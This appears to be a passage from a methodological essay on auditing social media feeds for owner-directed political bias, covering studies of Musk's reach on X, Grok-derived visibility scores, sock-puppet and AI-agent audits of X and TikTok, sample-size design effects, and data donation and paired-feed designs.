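The study's difference-in-differences estimate makes the effect look much larger. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports it as about 6.4 million extra views, with Musk's posts starting 4.43 million views ahead of the others. Those figures imply that before July Musk averaged about 4.7 million views per post and the comparison accounts a few hundred thousand. If Musk's views had grown by 57%, the same rate as everyone else's, his lead would still have widened by about 2.5 million views. Roughly 40% of the estimate therefore reflects how much larger his account already was. The 52% advantage is the fairer figure, and it is still substantial.

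On these averages, likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the comparison accounts. People were reacting more to political posts in general, which points to real interest and differs from the pattern of February 2023. But relative to the comparison accounts, Musk's views grew more than his likes. This could have happened because X showed his posts to people who cared less about them, or because news about Musk drew curious newcomers.

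In a second phase, Graham and Andrejevic left Musk aside and compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. They found a break on 14 July, after which, Iyer reports, the Republican accounts gained an additional 952,300 views. But these accounts had been ahead since before the endorsement, and the study found no significant partisan difference in retweets. Iyer suggests that Musk's own surge may have carried over to accounts that shared his views. If so, the Republican accounts could have gained views without X's staff intervening on those accounts.

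The choice of accounts weakens this phase further. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the Democrats were all lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's son. Commentators' work depends on attracting attention, so they may gain more of it than politicians during a campaign summer, even without algorithmic bias.

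The timing of the surge is almost useless as evidence because too much happened at once. Pixel Envy notes that the working paper never mentions the attempt on Trump's life, although the researchers' article for general readers does. Social Media Today reported Musk's announcement that Americans had spent a record 93 billion seconds on X in one day, up from an earlier record of 76 billion. Judging by the date of his post, that was 14 July, the same day the party accounts shifted. One busy day cannot explain why counts were still higher into October, but the campaign might. Biden withdrew on 21 July and was replaced by Harris, whose account was in the comparison group. This probably raised that group's growth and made Musk's advantage look smaller.

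Comparison accounts can control for a surge that lifts everybody, but not for the effect of the endorsement, because only Musk made it. He went on to give more than $100 million to a pro-Trump group and to interview Trump on X, all of which gave people new reasons to look at his posts. The hardest objection to answer in the study is that a feed that ranks by predicted engagement would have responded by showing those posts more widely, with no instruction from anyone.

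Follower growth probably explains little of the increase in views. Musk had nearly 129 million followers in February 2023 and more than 200 million by late October 2024. If growth was steady, he gained about 12 million between the endorsement and the end of the study, an increase of roughly 6%, while views rose by 138%. New followers may read more of his posts than existing ones do, but they would have to read far more to account for the difference.

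The view counts come from the company under suspicion. A change in how X counts views on every account would largely cancel out in the comparison, but outsiders could not tell a change to Musk's counts alone from a real increase in readers. In 2023 Platformer said there were good reasons to doubt Twitter's view counts. The websites Musk links to could provide a partial check, since their logs record how many visitors arrive from X. The data may also have gaps. X had restricted researchers' access to its API, so Graham and Andrejevic gathered the posts for the second phase with an open-source tool and could not guarantee that they had them all.

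Graham and Andrejevic are careful about most of this. The Independent quotes their conclusion that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift that disproportionately favoured Musk's account". To show that someone at X made such a shift on purpose, they would have needed the company's log of ranking changes for the days around 13 July, or the scores its system gave to Musk's posts and to others with the same predicted engagement. X's public code could not show this because the company had not updated it since July 2023. Prosecutors can demand internal records, and those investigating X in France may do so.

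Public data could still have narrowed the possible explanations. Google searches for Musk's name would show how much public interest had risen. Several of the right-wing commentators also publish on other platforms, and if their audiences there grew just as quickly, X's ranking would be an unlikely cause. A larger comparison group would help too. With ten comparison accounts, Musk's increase would be the largest of the 11 by chance about 9% of the time.

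### The claim that X favours Democrats

Some conservatives accuse X of the opposite bias. Schneider (2025), in *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, argued in August that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress at the expense of Republicans, and that after nearly three years Musk could no longer blame the previous management. Schneider works for the Media Research Center, an American group whose stated mission is to combat falsehoods and censorship in the media. The center had made the same accusation in a July 2024 report, which the Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* (2024) covered just after Musk's endorsement. On Graham and Andrejevic's figures, Republican accounts were pulling further ahead at that time.

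The Media Research Center's evidence is a "visibility score" from 0 to 100 for each account, which it presents as a measure of how much X promotes the account. The score is based on four factors (mass appeal, reputation, toxicity and follower retention) rather than view counts. The group attributes these factors to the chatbot Grok on its page about J.D. Vance, then a senator. Media Research Center (2025) describes the procedure more fully in a September study of news outlets. The researchers used a script to have Grok rate each outlet on the four factors, and averaged the results of three runs. They also asked Grok for the weights. Left-leaning outlets averaged 83 and right-leaning ones 72.

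A chatbot asked for a score will usually give a plausible one whether or not it has access to the real figure, and the published procedure doesn't show that Grok could read X's internal data. Averaging three runs makes the number steadier but doesn't show that it measures reach. The group also concluded, after asking Grok about politicians and Musk, that the chatbot relied heavily on left-wing sources and always sided with the left. If so, Grok's ratings of an outlet's reputation probably lean left too, and the visibility scores would reflect those ratings even if X's feed treated all the outlets alike.

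The comparison over time has a similar flaw. The Media Research Center says that 75% of right-leaning outlets had a reputation score below 65, the level at which it believes X suppresses an account, in 2024, and that only 29% did in 2025. It attributes the change to a drastic fall in censorship, but a new version of Grok could have produced the same result. A before-and-after comparison requires the same scoring method on both dates, and the method seems to have changed. Under the published weights, Vance's overall score of about 58 in 2024 is possible only if a high toxicity score raises an account's overall score, while the 2025 averages are possible only if it lowers it.

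*On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, a 2024 Washington Post analysis reprinted by Reader Supported News, looked at some of the most active congressional accounts, half of them from each party. Republicans wrote virtually all the posts that went hugely viral, and their posts collectively received billions more views. These counts are evidence against the Media Research Center's claim, but they don't quite refute it, since Republicans might have received even more views from a neutral feed. Anyone alleging a large handicap still has to explain why Republicans were so far ahead.

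Researchers could test the claim if X released the real reputation scores or someone leaked them. If X suppresses accounts below 65, accounts scoring 64 should get far fewer views than otherwise similar accounts scoring 66. Researchers could also check whether more Republicans than Democrats fall just short of 65. Positive results on both tests would show that X has a rule that hurts Republicans. To call the rule owner-directed, the Media Research Center would also need evidence that Musk chose to keep it and an explanation of what he gained by handicapping the party he was spending heavily to elect.

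## Running test accounts: sock-puppet audits

To find out who sees a post and whether those people have any interest in its author, a researcher can open new accounts on the platform, called sock puppets, and record what appears in their feeds. View counts don't include this information. Since the researcher decides whom each sock puppet follows and what it likes, a consistent difference between two groups of them should come from the way the platform treats them.

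### Setting up and training the accounts

A platform has some information about a user as soon as they register. X requires new users to choose at least three interests, so *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used a program to choose them at random, along with birth dates between 1990 and 1999. Opening false accounts usually breaks a platform's terms and can carry legal risk, so researchers often consult lawyers first.

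Everything else the platform can observe should be the same across the groups, or vary at random. Location is the hardest to control because a phone reveals it in several ways. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) routed each account through a server in New York, Texas or Georgia and also faked its GPS position. Timing matters too, because if the left-leaning accounts log in before a debate and the right-leaning ones after it, the debate's effect on recommendations will look like a political skew.

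Each account also needs its own clean browser. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, ran 100 puppets that read articles on other websites and then returned to YouTube without logging in. Their recommendations moved closer to known false claims in Chrome with default settings, but not in Brave, which blocks trackers. The shift was tiny and the results are preliminary, but they suggest that an auditor who reads the news in the same browser could contaminate a test account.

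Auditors train a test account by giving the platform evidence of an interest. On X, following a few accounts may be enough. On TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues had each partisan account watch up to 400 videos in a day, all favouring one party. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) found that watching partisan videos was not enough to change what TikTok recommended. They had better results when the accounts searched for a partisan channel by name and then watched ten of its videos, repeating this for five channels a day over three days.

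Researchers have to check that each account's training worked, usually by looking at whether its For You feed now leans the intended way. Yan and Wu trained 20 accounts and kept the 17 that passed, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning. Excluding the failed accounts makes sense, but it can hide a finding. If a platform kept showing Republican videos to accounts trained as Democratic, those accounts would fail the check, and the study would lose its best evidence of bias.

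### Recording, labelling and comparing the feeds

It is difficult to record a feed without changing it. TikTok videos play as soon as they load, so recording them also gives TikTok data on what the account watches. X takes into account how long a user lingers on a post. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, each post stayed on the screen while a language model selected a reaction, so X could have treated the model's computing time as a sign of interest. A program that spends the same time on every post partly avoids this problem.

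Someone then has to label tens of thousands of posts. Ibrahim and colleagues gave video transcripts to three language models and took a majority vote. At least two of the three agreed on a video's political stance 89.4% of the time. Hashtags would have been a poor substitute, because #trump was among the six most common hashtags on Democratic-aligned channels. The method's weak point was that only 22.8% of the distinct videos had transcripts, though the researchers found no significant difference in partisan mix between these and a large sample of the others.

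Labelling errors do the most damage when they consistently favour one political side. If a model mistakes sarcastic attacks on Trump for praise, the audit will show a rightward skew that isn't in the feed. Hand-checking a random sample helps, but the sample has to be large enough to cover the rarer categories. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used 200 hand-labelled posts. If a tenth of them were left-leaning, the check on that category would cover about 20 posts.

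Lost accounts can distort the final comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues started 567 week-long runs and kept 323, after losing others to TikTok's bot detection and to internet outages. They matched each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week. If one had watched 900 videos and the other 600, they used only the first 600 of each, because the platform adjusts a feed as the account watches more. They also excluded pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. These steps keep the pairs comparable, but if TikTok had caught one kind of account more often than the other, the remaining accounts might still be unusual.

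### What fresh and trained accounts can show

A new account follows nobody and has no history, so its feed shows the platform's defaults. This makes it useful for detecting a boost that applies to everyone, because nothing in the user's activity would explain why the owner's posts appear. But a system with no data about a user tends to show whatever is popular, and on X in 2024 the most viral posts came overwhelmingly from Republicans. A right-leaning default feed could therefore reflect popularity rather than a boost.

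A trained account shows how the platform responds to a particular kind of user. An owner who wanted to help one party without making it obvious could leave the platform's defaults unchanged, show that party's posts to its opponents, and hide the other side's posts from its supporters. An auditor who used only fresh accounts, or only accounts trained on one side, would miss this. The auditor needs matched accounts on both sides, and preferably some trained on cooking or football, since many real users have no strong interest in politics.

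### Four audits of Twitter and X

The test accounts in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022 and copied the first 50 posts from each feed, ranked and chronological. The researchers scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). On average, the ranked feed scored 0.12 further right than the chronological feed. Following a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved the score by 1.54, about 13 times as much. Part of the 0.12 shift may come from the ranked feed showing less political content rather than favouring the right. For left-leaning accounts, it cut election content from 30.5% of posts to 24.9%, and replacing political posts with apolitical ones pulls a left-leaning average towards zero.

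It is hard to say that the owner gained from this skew. Musk had completed his purchase of Twitter less than a week before the first session, and the ranked feed had already leaned right in 2020, so even if the lean suited him, it probably predated his ownership.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* looked at out-of-network posts two years later, when Musk was campaigning for Trump. It used 120 accounts in four groups of 30. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets and four party accounts, the balanced ones followed a mixture, and the neutral ones followed nobody. Between 2 October and 19 November 2024, the accounts collected 9.79 million posts. The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of a feed, assuming that the top 20% receive 70% of the attention.

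The neutral accounts saw more posts from right-leaning authors than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the gap narrowed to 31% against 21%, so a small number of prominent authors produced much of the imbalance. The partisan accounts mostly received posts from their own side, and they saw the most amplified authors over 50% more than the balanced accounts did.

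This skew favored Musk's candidate, but there is less sign of special treatment for Musk himself. The left-leaning accounts saw less of Musk than the balanced accounts did, and he was among the three authors whose exposure fell the most, so X was evidently still adjusting the reach of his posts to the viewer. That doesn't rule out a boost, since X could multiply his posts' scores by the same factor for every viewer and still leave them lower for left-leaning accounts. To find such a boost, the researchers would have had to compare Musk with similarly popular authors within the same feeds.

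*Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds* (Hays, 2024) describes a smaller but more direct test of the owner's reach. The business magazine Fortune set up 12 accounts with interests such as fashion, sport and finance. It used each account on X for five minutes a day over five days in late October 2024, collecting about 4,500 posts in total. None of the accounts followed Musk or engaged with his posts, but at least one of his posts appeared in about 90% of the sessions, and one was among the first three posts in two-thirds of them. Between 55% and 82% of the political content was clearly for Trump or against Harris, and only 46 of the collected posts were clearly for Harris.

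Musk plainly gained from this, both as a publisher and as a campaigner. Two former Twitter employees told Hays that it could not have happened organically, and one thought a "manual override" was almost certainly at work. Their experience makes this worth taking seriously, but neither appears to have seen an override, and the ranking system had changed a great deal since Musk took over. Musk was also the most followed person on X and sometimes posted 20 or more times a day, so a system that shows newcomers popular posts would show them many of his. Hays reports that no other account appeared as often, but without figures for other prolific and popular accounts, it is difficult to tell how much of this was excessive.

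The change over the five days is more puzzling. X showed eight of the 12 accounts nothing from Musk on the first day, then more and more of his posts. One account went from two in a session to 22. If X were only showing popular posts to new accounts, Musk's share should have been highest at the start, when X had the least data on them. An override might explain the rise, but only if it did not affect most accounts on their first day. Or the testers may have paused over Musk's posts to log them, and X may have counted the pauses as interest. A program that scrolled at a fixed speed could have settled this. One tester also told X that the account was not interested in Musk, and X then showed it more than twice as many of his posts. But that was a single account, and nearly all of them were getting more of his posts at the time.

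In 2025, Sky News tested X in Britain using nine new accounts with left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral interests. *X's Right-Wing Bias in UK, Tigray's Illicit Gold Rush*, a digest from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, summarizes the results. Over two weeks, the accounts received 90,000 posts from 22,000 authors. Working with academics, Sky used a language model to classify nearly 6,000 of the authors by political alignment. More than 60% of the political content came from right-wing authors, and the neutral accounts saw twice as much from the right as from the left. Over half of the political posts came from authors Sky classed as extreme.

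The possible benefit to Musk is clearest in the case of Rupert Lowe, a British politician. According to Prospect, a British magazine, the analysis found that Lowe's posts were significantly over-represented compared with those of other British politicians. Musk endorsed Lowe's party, Restore Britain, soon after it was registered in February 2026. Sky had already run its test by then, so the endorsement cannot have caused the result, though Musk may have favoured Lowe earlier. Prospect also notes that Lowe's posts were popular with parts of the right before Musk noticed him. A useful comparison would be with politicians whom Musk had ignored but whose posts drew a similar response from the people who saw them.

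### Two audits of TikTok

Every week from 30 April to early November 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues opened 21 new TikTok accounts (nine Democratic, nine Republican and three neutral). They trained each account for a day, then played videos from its For You feed for six days, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid detection. The Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the difference. The researchers had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok's bot detection stopped them after 11 November.

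The skew remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. This is notable because controlling for engagement can hide a boost, as the invented regression example showed. Ranking by engagement could still explain the skew, because TikTok also knows how long people watch each video, which outsiders cannot see, and Republican viewers may watch attack videos for longer. The researchers registered their plan before analysing the data, though only shortly before they finished collecting it.

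The skew suited ByteDance, which had a commercial reason to want Trump to win. In April 2024 American lawmakers passed a bill that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020, but he opposed a ban during the 2024 campaign. The study began after the bill passed, so it has no earlier feeds to show whether the skew appeared when ByteDance's interest did. American critics of TikTok worried more about influence by the Chinese government, and it is much less obvious that China would have preferred Trump.

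In April 2025, Yan and Wu found a skew in TikTok's ordering of comments, with no apparent benefit to the company's owner. Their test accounts opened 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 election that had drawn comments from both left and right. All the groups of accounts saw nearly the same comments, with an average Jaccard distance below 0.08 (0 means identical sets and 1 means nothing in common). The order varied more, and differed greatly on a quarter of the videos. On some videos, accounts from opposite sides differed significantly more than accounts from the same side. A closer look at five videos gave preliminary evidence that the order sometimes favoured comments an account would agree with.

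That looks like personalisation. But comment order would be a convenient place for an owner to intervene, because TikTok's website fits only five or six comments on a screen and users cannot change the order. To test for owner intervention, auditors could use videos about TikTok itself and check whether critical comments rank lower than equally popular friendly ones.

### Why 90,000 posts can amount to 180

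A simple random sample of 90,000 posts would measure a share of 60% to within about 0.3 percentage points. Sky's estimate is probably less precise, because its 90,000 posts came from nine accounts and posts in the same feed tend to resemble one another. An account that lingered on a post about immigration on its first day may see many more such posts over the next two weeks.

The within-account correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if posts from the same account are no more alike than posts from different ones, and 1 if each account sees only one kind of post. With m posts per account:

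design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = total posts ÷ design effect

Suppose ρ is only 0.05. With 10,000 posts per account, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501. Dividing the 90,000 posts by 501 gives an effective sample of about 180. The margin of error on a share of 60% grows from 0.3 to about 7 percentage points.

Collecting more posts barely helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed the number of accounts divided by ρ, which here is 9 ÷ 0.05, or 180.

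| Accounts | Posts per account | Total posts | Effective sample (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 151 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 180 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 1,766 |

Sky could have collected only 100 political posts from each of its nine accounts and lost little precision. The same 90,000 posts spread over 90 accounts would have been almost ten times as informative.

The problem gets worse when researchers divide the accounts into groups. If three of Sky's nine accounts were neutral, their effective sample would be at most 60. They saw twice as much from the right as from the left, so about 67% of their partisan content was right-wing, give or take 12 points. An even split would still be unlikely. But if ρ were 0.2, the effective sample would fall to 15 and the margin would widen to 24 points, enough to include an even split. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own data,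 although the estimate from three accounts would be very rough.

The same calculation puts the other feed audits on a common scale. The value of ρ surely differs between studies, so the last column is only a guide.

| Audit | Accounts or runs | Posts or videos | Effective sample if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIJN (on Sky News) | 9 | 90,000 | 180 |
| Hays | 12 | 4,500 | 230 |
| *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* | 18 | 90,544 | 360 |
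| *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* | 120 | 9,790,000 | 2,400 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 323 | 284,093 | 6,300 |
| *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* | 1,120 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Fortune's 4,500 posts had a slightly larger effective size than Sky's 90,000. The largest collection, with nearly 10 million posts, ranks third by this measure because it came from only 120 accounts.

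A small study can recover some precision by comparing two feeds of the same account, because the account's peculiarities affect both. The 2022 midterm audit did this. Its statistical model treated the 90,544 posts as 1,728 observations (18 accounts × 48 sessions × 2 feeds) and allowed each account its own typical level. This helps explain how the audit could detect a shift as small as 0.12 with so few accounts.

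Accounts can also resemble one another. The 1,120 accounts in the audit with AI agents had only 14 different personalities, each shared by 80 accounts. The researchers therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole personalities instead of single accounts. This is the right choice for estimating how X treats users in general, but it makes the effective sample considerably smaller than the table suggests. Adding accounts also can't show whether the results hold at other times. All the accounts in an audit see the same election, and a feed may look quite different in a quieter week.

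### Whether puppets behave enough like people

The most common complaint about sock puppets is that they don't use social media the way real people do. For example, the partisan accounts in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* followed 14 news and party accounts and never liked anything. *AuditAgent*, which proposes using language models to operate test accounts, describes puppets with fixed scripts as behaving very differently from real users.

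*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* defends passive accounts by citing a survey in which the least active three-quarters of American Twitter users posted a median of zero times a month. But people who never post may still like posts, click on links and linger, all of which influences ranking. Passive accounts also have an ethical advantage, because a puppet that likes and shares posts adds to the distortion the audit is meant to measure.

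How realistic test accounts need to be depends on the claim. To estimate how much right-wing content the average British user sees, an auditor needs accounts that behave like average British users. But an auditor trying to show that X favours Musk over an equally popular author can use almost any account, as long as its behaviour favours neither. Detection is a more serious worry for this second kind of claim, because a platform that can recognise test accounts well enough to block them could also show them a less biased feed than everyone else gets. None of these audits found evidence of that, but they were not designed to look for it.

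Researchers can make puppets more realistic by giving them real people's viewing histories. In a 2024 study of YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each pair of what they called counterfactual bots the history of one real user. One bot then kept watching what that user had watched, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Because both bots started with the same history, any later difference between them showed what the user's own choices had added to the recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

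This design uses real viewing histories, which addresses much of the complaint. The twin's later behaviour is still artificial, because no one picks every video by a fixed rule. The method also requires detailed records of what people watched. To test for owner-directed bias, an auditor could create twins of users who had never engaged with the owner and count how often the owner's posts reached the twins.

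The other approach uses a language model to choose the account's actions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* based its 14 personalities on US census data and nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left". OpenAI's GPT-4o first chose whom each account would follow from X's suggestions. It then read each post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, with four ten-minute sessions a day on each feed.

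The main advantage of this design is that the researchers could change the profile information X received without changing how the account behaved. Within each personality, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 differed from it only in apparent age, gender or location. Averaged over all the personalities, these changes had almost no effect on what X showed. For individual personalities, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of them are probably false positives. The same design could test for owner-directed bias. Half the accounts with a given personality could follow Musk and the other half an equally popular celebrity, and the auditor could compare the political content of the posts they were shown from other accounts.

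These agents are less validated than their realism might suggest. The researchers used the 200 hand-labelled posts to test the content labels, but did not compare the agents' choices with those of real users. They cite earlier work in which GPT-3, given a person's background, reproduced the spread of human answers to political questions, but answering a survey differs from scrolling through a feed. They also argue that any bias in GPT-4o cancels out between accounts that share a personality. That argument is reasonable for the tests of age, gender and location, but weaker for comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning users. If GPT-4o plays a conservative as a caricature who likes every attack on Democrats, X will show that account more of these attacks than most conservatives would see.

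The agents were probably also more active than most people, since they had to react to at least one post in five. This gave X a strong signal and may have exaggerated the personalisation. To validate the agents properly, researchers would show the same posts to real people and to agents modelled on them, and check how often they made the same choices. They would then compare the feeds each group received over several weeks, which would require access to real people's feeds.

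## Collecting what real users see

Researchers need feeds from real people to learn whether test accounts are shown the same content as the public. Platforms seldom provide these feeds, so researchers ask users to donate a record of what appeared on their screens. Volunteers can install a browser extension that copies posts as they load, let an app record their phone screen, or request their personal data from the platform and pass it on.

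### Browser extensions and phone capture

A browser extension can record whatever a volunteer's browser displays, including the author, text and position of every post in a feed, so researchers don't have to trust the platform's own records. However, the extension misses everything the volunteer sees in a phone app, and people who use X on a computer may differ from those who use it on a phone.

Most studies recruit volunteers for a few days or weeks, but the National Internet Observatory (NIO), based at Northeastern University in the United States, keeps a standing panel. According to NIO's *For Researchers*, its extension has collected browsing data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active now. NIO pays $10 to $15 for 30 days' participation. Its slides list the steps between seeing an advertisement and completing 30 active days, including a consent form,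 a survey, a download and an activation. Volunteers can drop out at any step, so a panel of this size needs constant recruitment. The advantage of a standing panel is that if an owner unexpectedly endorses a candidate, it already has data from before the endorsement, which a study started the next day would lack.

An extension could also pick up private messages and friends' posts, so careful researchers limit what it collects. The consent form in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) said the extension would remove identifying details before any data left the browser and uninstall itself when the study ended. Northeastern University gives participants pseudonyms and lets outsiders analyse the data only in a secure environment that the data cannot leave. Its extension page says journalists can apply for access, but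 the current call for proposals is open only to academics.

That call offers data on web browsing and searches, and lists social media data as still to come. *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, which describes an August 2026 workshop, lists what participants "see and do on social media" among the data available to researchers. If the social media data covers X in enough detail, the panel could become one of the best places to look for owner-directed bias.

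Collecting this data is harder on phones. The National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026) describes records of what people see on their phones as even rarer than other data on social media use, although much online activity takes place there. The Observatory's panel has apps for Android and iOS, and pays participants $10 for using one for 30 days. Screenshots capture almost anything on the screen, including videos and the layout of a feed, but researchers have to turn the images into data. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used a language model that can interpret images to label 34,000 smartphone screenshots. The model used signs such as an open "Following" tab or the absence of a follow button to judge whether a post came from an account the user already followed. An auditor could use the same signs to identify out-of-network posts.

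Screenshots also capture bank balances and private chats. *Crepe* (2024) presents a tool that lets researchers extract only chosen items from the screen. Drop-out is probably at least as high in phone studies as in browser studies, because volunteers are asked to expose a more personal device.

### Personal data exports

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. These exports are especially useful to researchers because they cover the past. After an owner's surprise endorsement, a researcher can still ask volunteers for their viewing histories from the weeks before it. Exports also make privacy easier to protect. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) describes donation tools that filter the file on the volunteer's own device and send researchers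 only the relevant parts.

The company under suspicion produces the data export, so researchers need to check it. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*. They ran test accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube in late 2024, logged everything the accounts watched over nearly 30 sessions on each platform, then requested the exports and compared them with their logs.

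| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing recorded in the export | 100% | All of the home feed, but no videos from the reels feed | 99.5% |
| Period covered | About 6 months for some users, 15 for others | 1 or 2 weeks | The account's lifetime |
| Details of each item | Link and time | Author and time | Link, title, author and time |
| Advertisements marked | No | Yes | Yes |

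TikTok did best, although users in the same country sometimes received histories of very different lengths. About 12% of the entries in one YouTube export were missing from a later one. Most of these were advertisements, and the rest were videos that had since disappeared from the platform. Researchers investigating whether a platform removes its critics' videos should therefore collect exports early and often, because a later export could omit the very videos they need.

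An incomplete export can easily look complete. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared companies' responses from 2018 and 2023 and found that Amazon and Apple had left data out of the earlier ones, which became clear only from the later responses.

Even a perfect viewing history is limited evidence of favouritism. TikTok's history lists a link and a time for each video, but not whether the user found it through the For You feed or a search, or which other videos the system considered. A researcher could use it to show that people saw fewer videos critical of TikTok after a certain date, but would need another source to show that the ranking had changed.

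Karnam and colleagues did not test X, where requesting data is more difficult. Hase and colleagues found that users might have to enter a password, complete two-factor authentication and provide a copy of their ID, and that they could not request only particular kinds of data. The researchers also identified 14 recurring obstacles across 12 data donation projects and blamed most of them on platforms' failure to comply with the law.

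Data donation studies can lose many participants. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* surveyed 2,318 German social media users in 2024 and asked them to donate exports of their data. Only 297 (12.8%) did. In a second round about six months later, 68% of those donors had left the study or did not donate again. Donors could also delete entries before sending their files. Those who did, mostly first-time donors, sent considerably less complete data. Facebook changed its export format during the second round, which broke the researchers' software and spoiled an unknown number of donations.

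Volunteers received €5 for their first donation and €3 for each further platform, so the 422 donations in the first round would have cost about €1,860. Finding the donors cost more, because the researchers had to survey nearly eight people for each one. The sample included only 49 TikTok users, too few to detect anything but a large skew.

### Recording two feeds at the same moment

The strongest observational design captures a user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment, because a record of what they saw does not show what they would have seen without the algorithm. The user's interests, the accounts they follow and the day's news are the same for both feeds, so any difference must come from how the platform selects and ranks posts, including how it responds to the user's past behaviour.

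*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* used this design from 11 to 27 February 2023. The team, led by Smitha Milli, recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the top of their algorithmic feed while an overlay hid the posts. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to retrieve the latest posts from the accounts each participant followed. The extension collected only public posts and no advertisements. Participants then answered questions about the first ten posts from each feed, shown together in random order.

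The algorithm chose posts that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants preferred the political posts in their chronological feeds to the ones it chose. These results support engagement ranking as the main alternative explanation to owner direction, because engagement ranking would give more reach to a party whose supporters wrote more hostile posts.

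People's stated preferences are also an awkward baseline. When the researchers reordered each person's posts by stated preference, hostility fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. A Democrat's ideal feed might contain very few Republicans, so showing more of them is not in itself evidence of favouritism.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, which matters less for detecting a difference between the two feeds than for estimating its average size. A more serious problem is that the algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. If Twitter had been promoting Musk for months, some users would have followed him as a result. His posts would then appear in both their feeds, and the comparison would understate the promotion. Comparing feeds also can't detect a ban that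 applies to both, or measure how weeks of exposure affect people. Researchers can better study the effects of exposure by assigning users to feeds at random, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

### Musk's account in both feeds

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (May 2026), Alexandros Efstratiou and three colleagues at the University of Washington used the team's published data to examine which accounts had gained visibility. About 77% of the original participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, gender, race, education, income and reasons for using Twitter. They counted, separately for each feed, how many of these 376 people had at least one post by a given account.

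| Account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 | 1.90 |
| US president (@POTUS) | 74 | 68 | 0.92 |
| Jack Posobiec | 31 | 63 | 2.03 |
| @hodgetwins | 11 | 50 | 4.55 |
| New York Times | 56 | 23 | 0.41 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 | 0.23 |

Musk reached 94 participants (25%) in the chronological feed and 179 (48%) in the algorithmic one, an increase of 90%. The president's reach fell by 8%, a loss of six people that could easily be chance. Relative to the president's, Musk's reach slightly more than doubled in the algorithmic feed (1.90 ÷ 0.92 = 2.07). Chance cannot plausibly explain Musk's gain. At worst, if none of the 94 people were among the 179, the difference would still be about five standard errors from zero.

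In the table, Posobiec's reach grew by a slightly larger ratio than Musk's, and @hodgetwins's grew by a far larger one. Ratios favor small accounts, because an account that starts with 11 people has much more room to grow than one that starts with a quarter of the sample. Musk gained the most people, 85, well ahead of @hodgetwins in second place with 39. But Musk's account was not the only one whose reach doubled, and the president's account was a poor comparison because official accounts tended to lose reach in the algorithmic feed.

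In this case there is also evidence that the boost was ordered, because Twitter's engineers reportedly raised the ranking scores of Musk's posts on 13 February, the third day of data collection. This makes the result a useful positive control, showing that paired feeds can detect a boost to the owner's posts. Without the leaks, the result could also be explained by Musk being famous and many people enjoying arguing with him.

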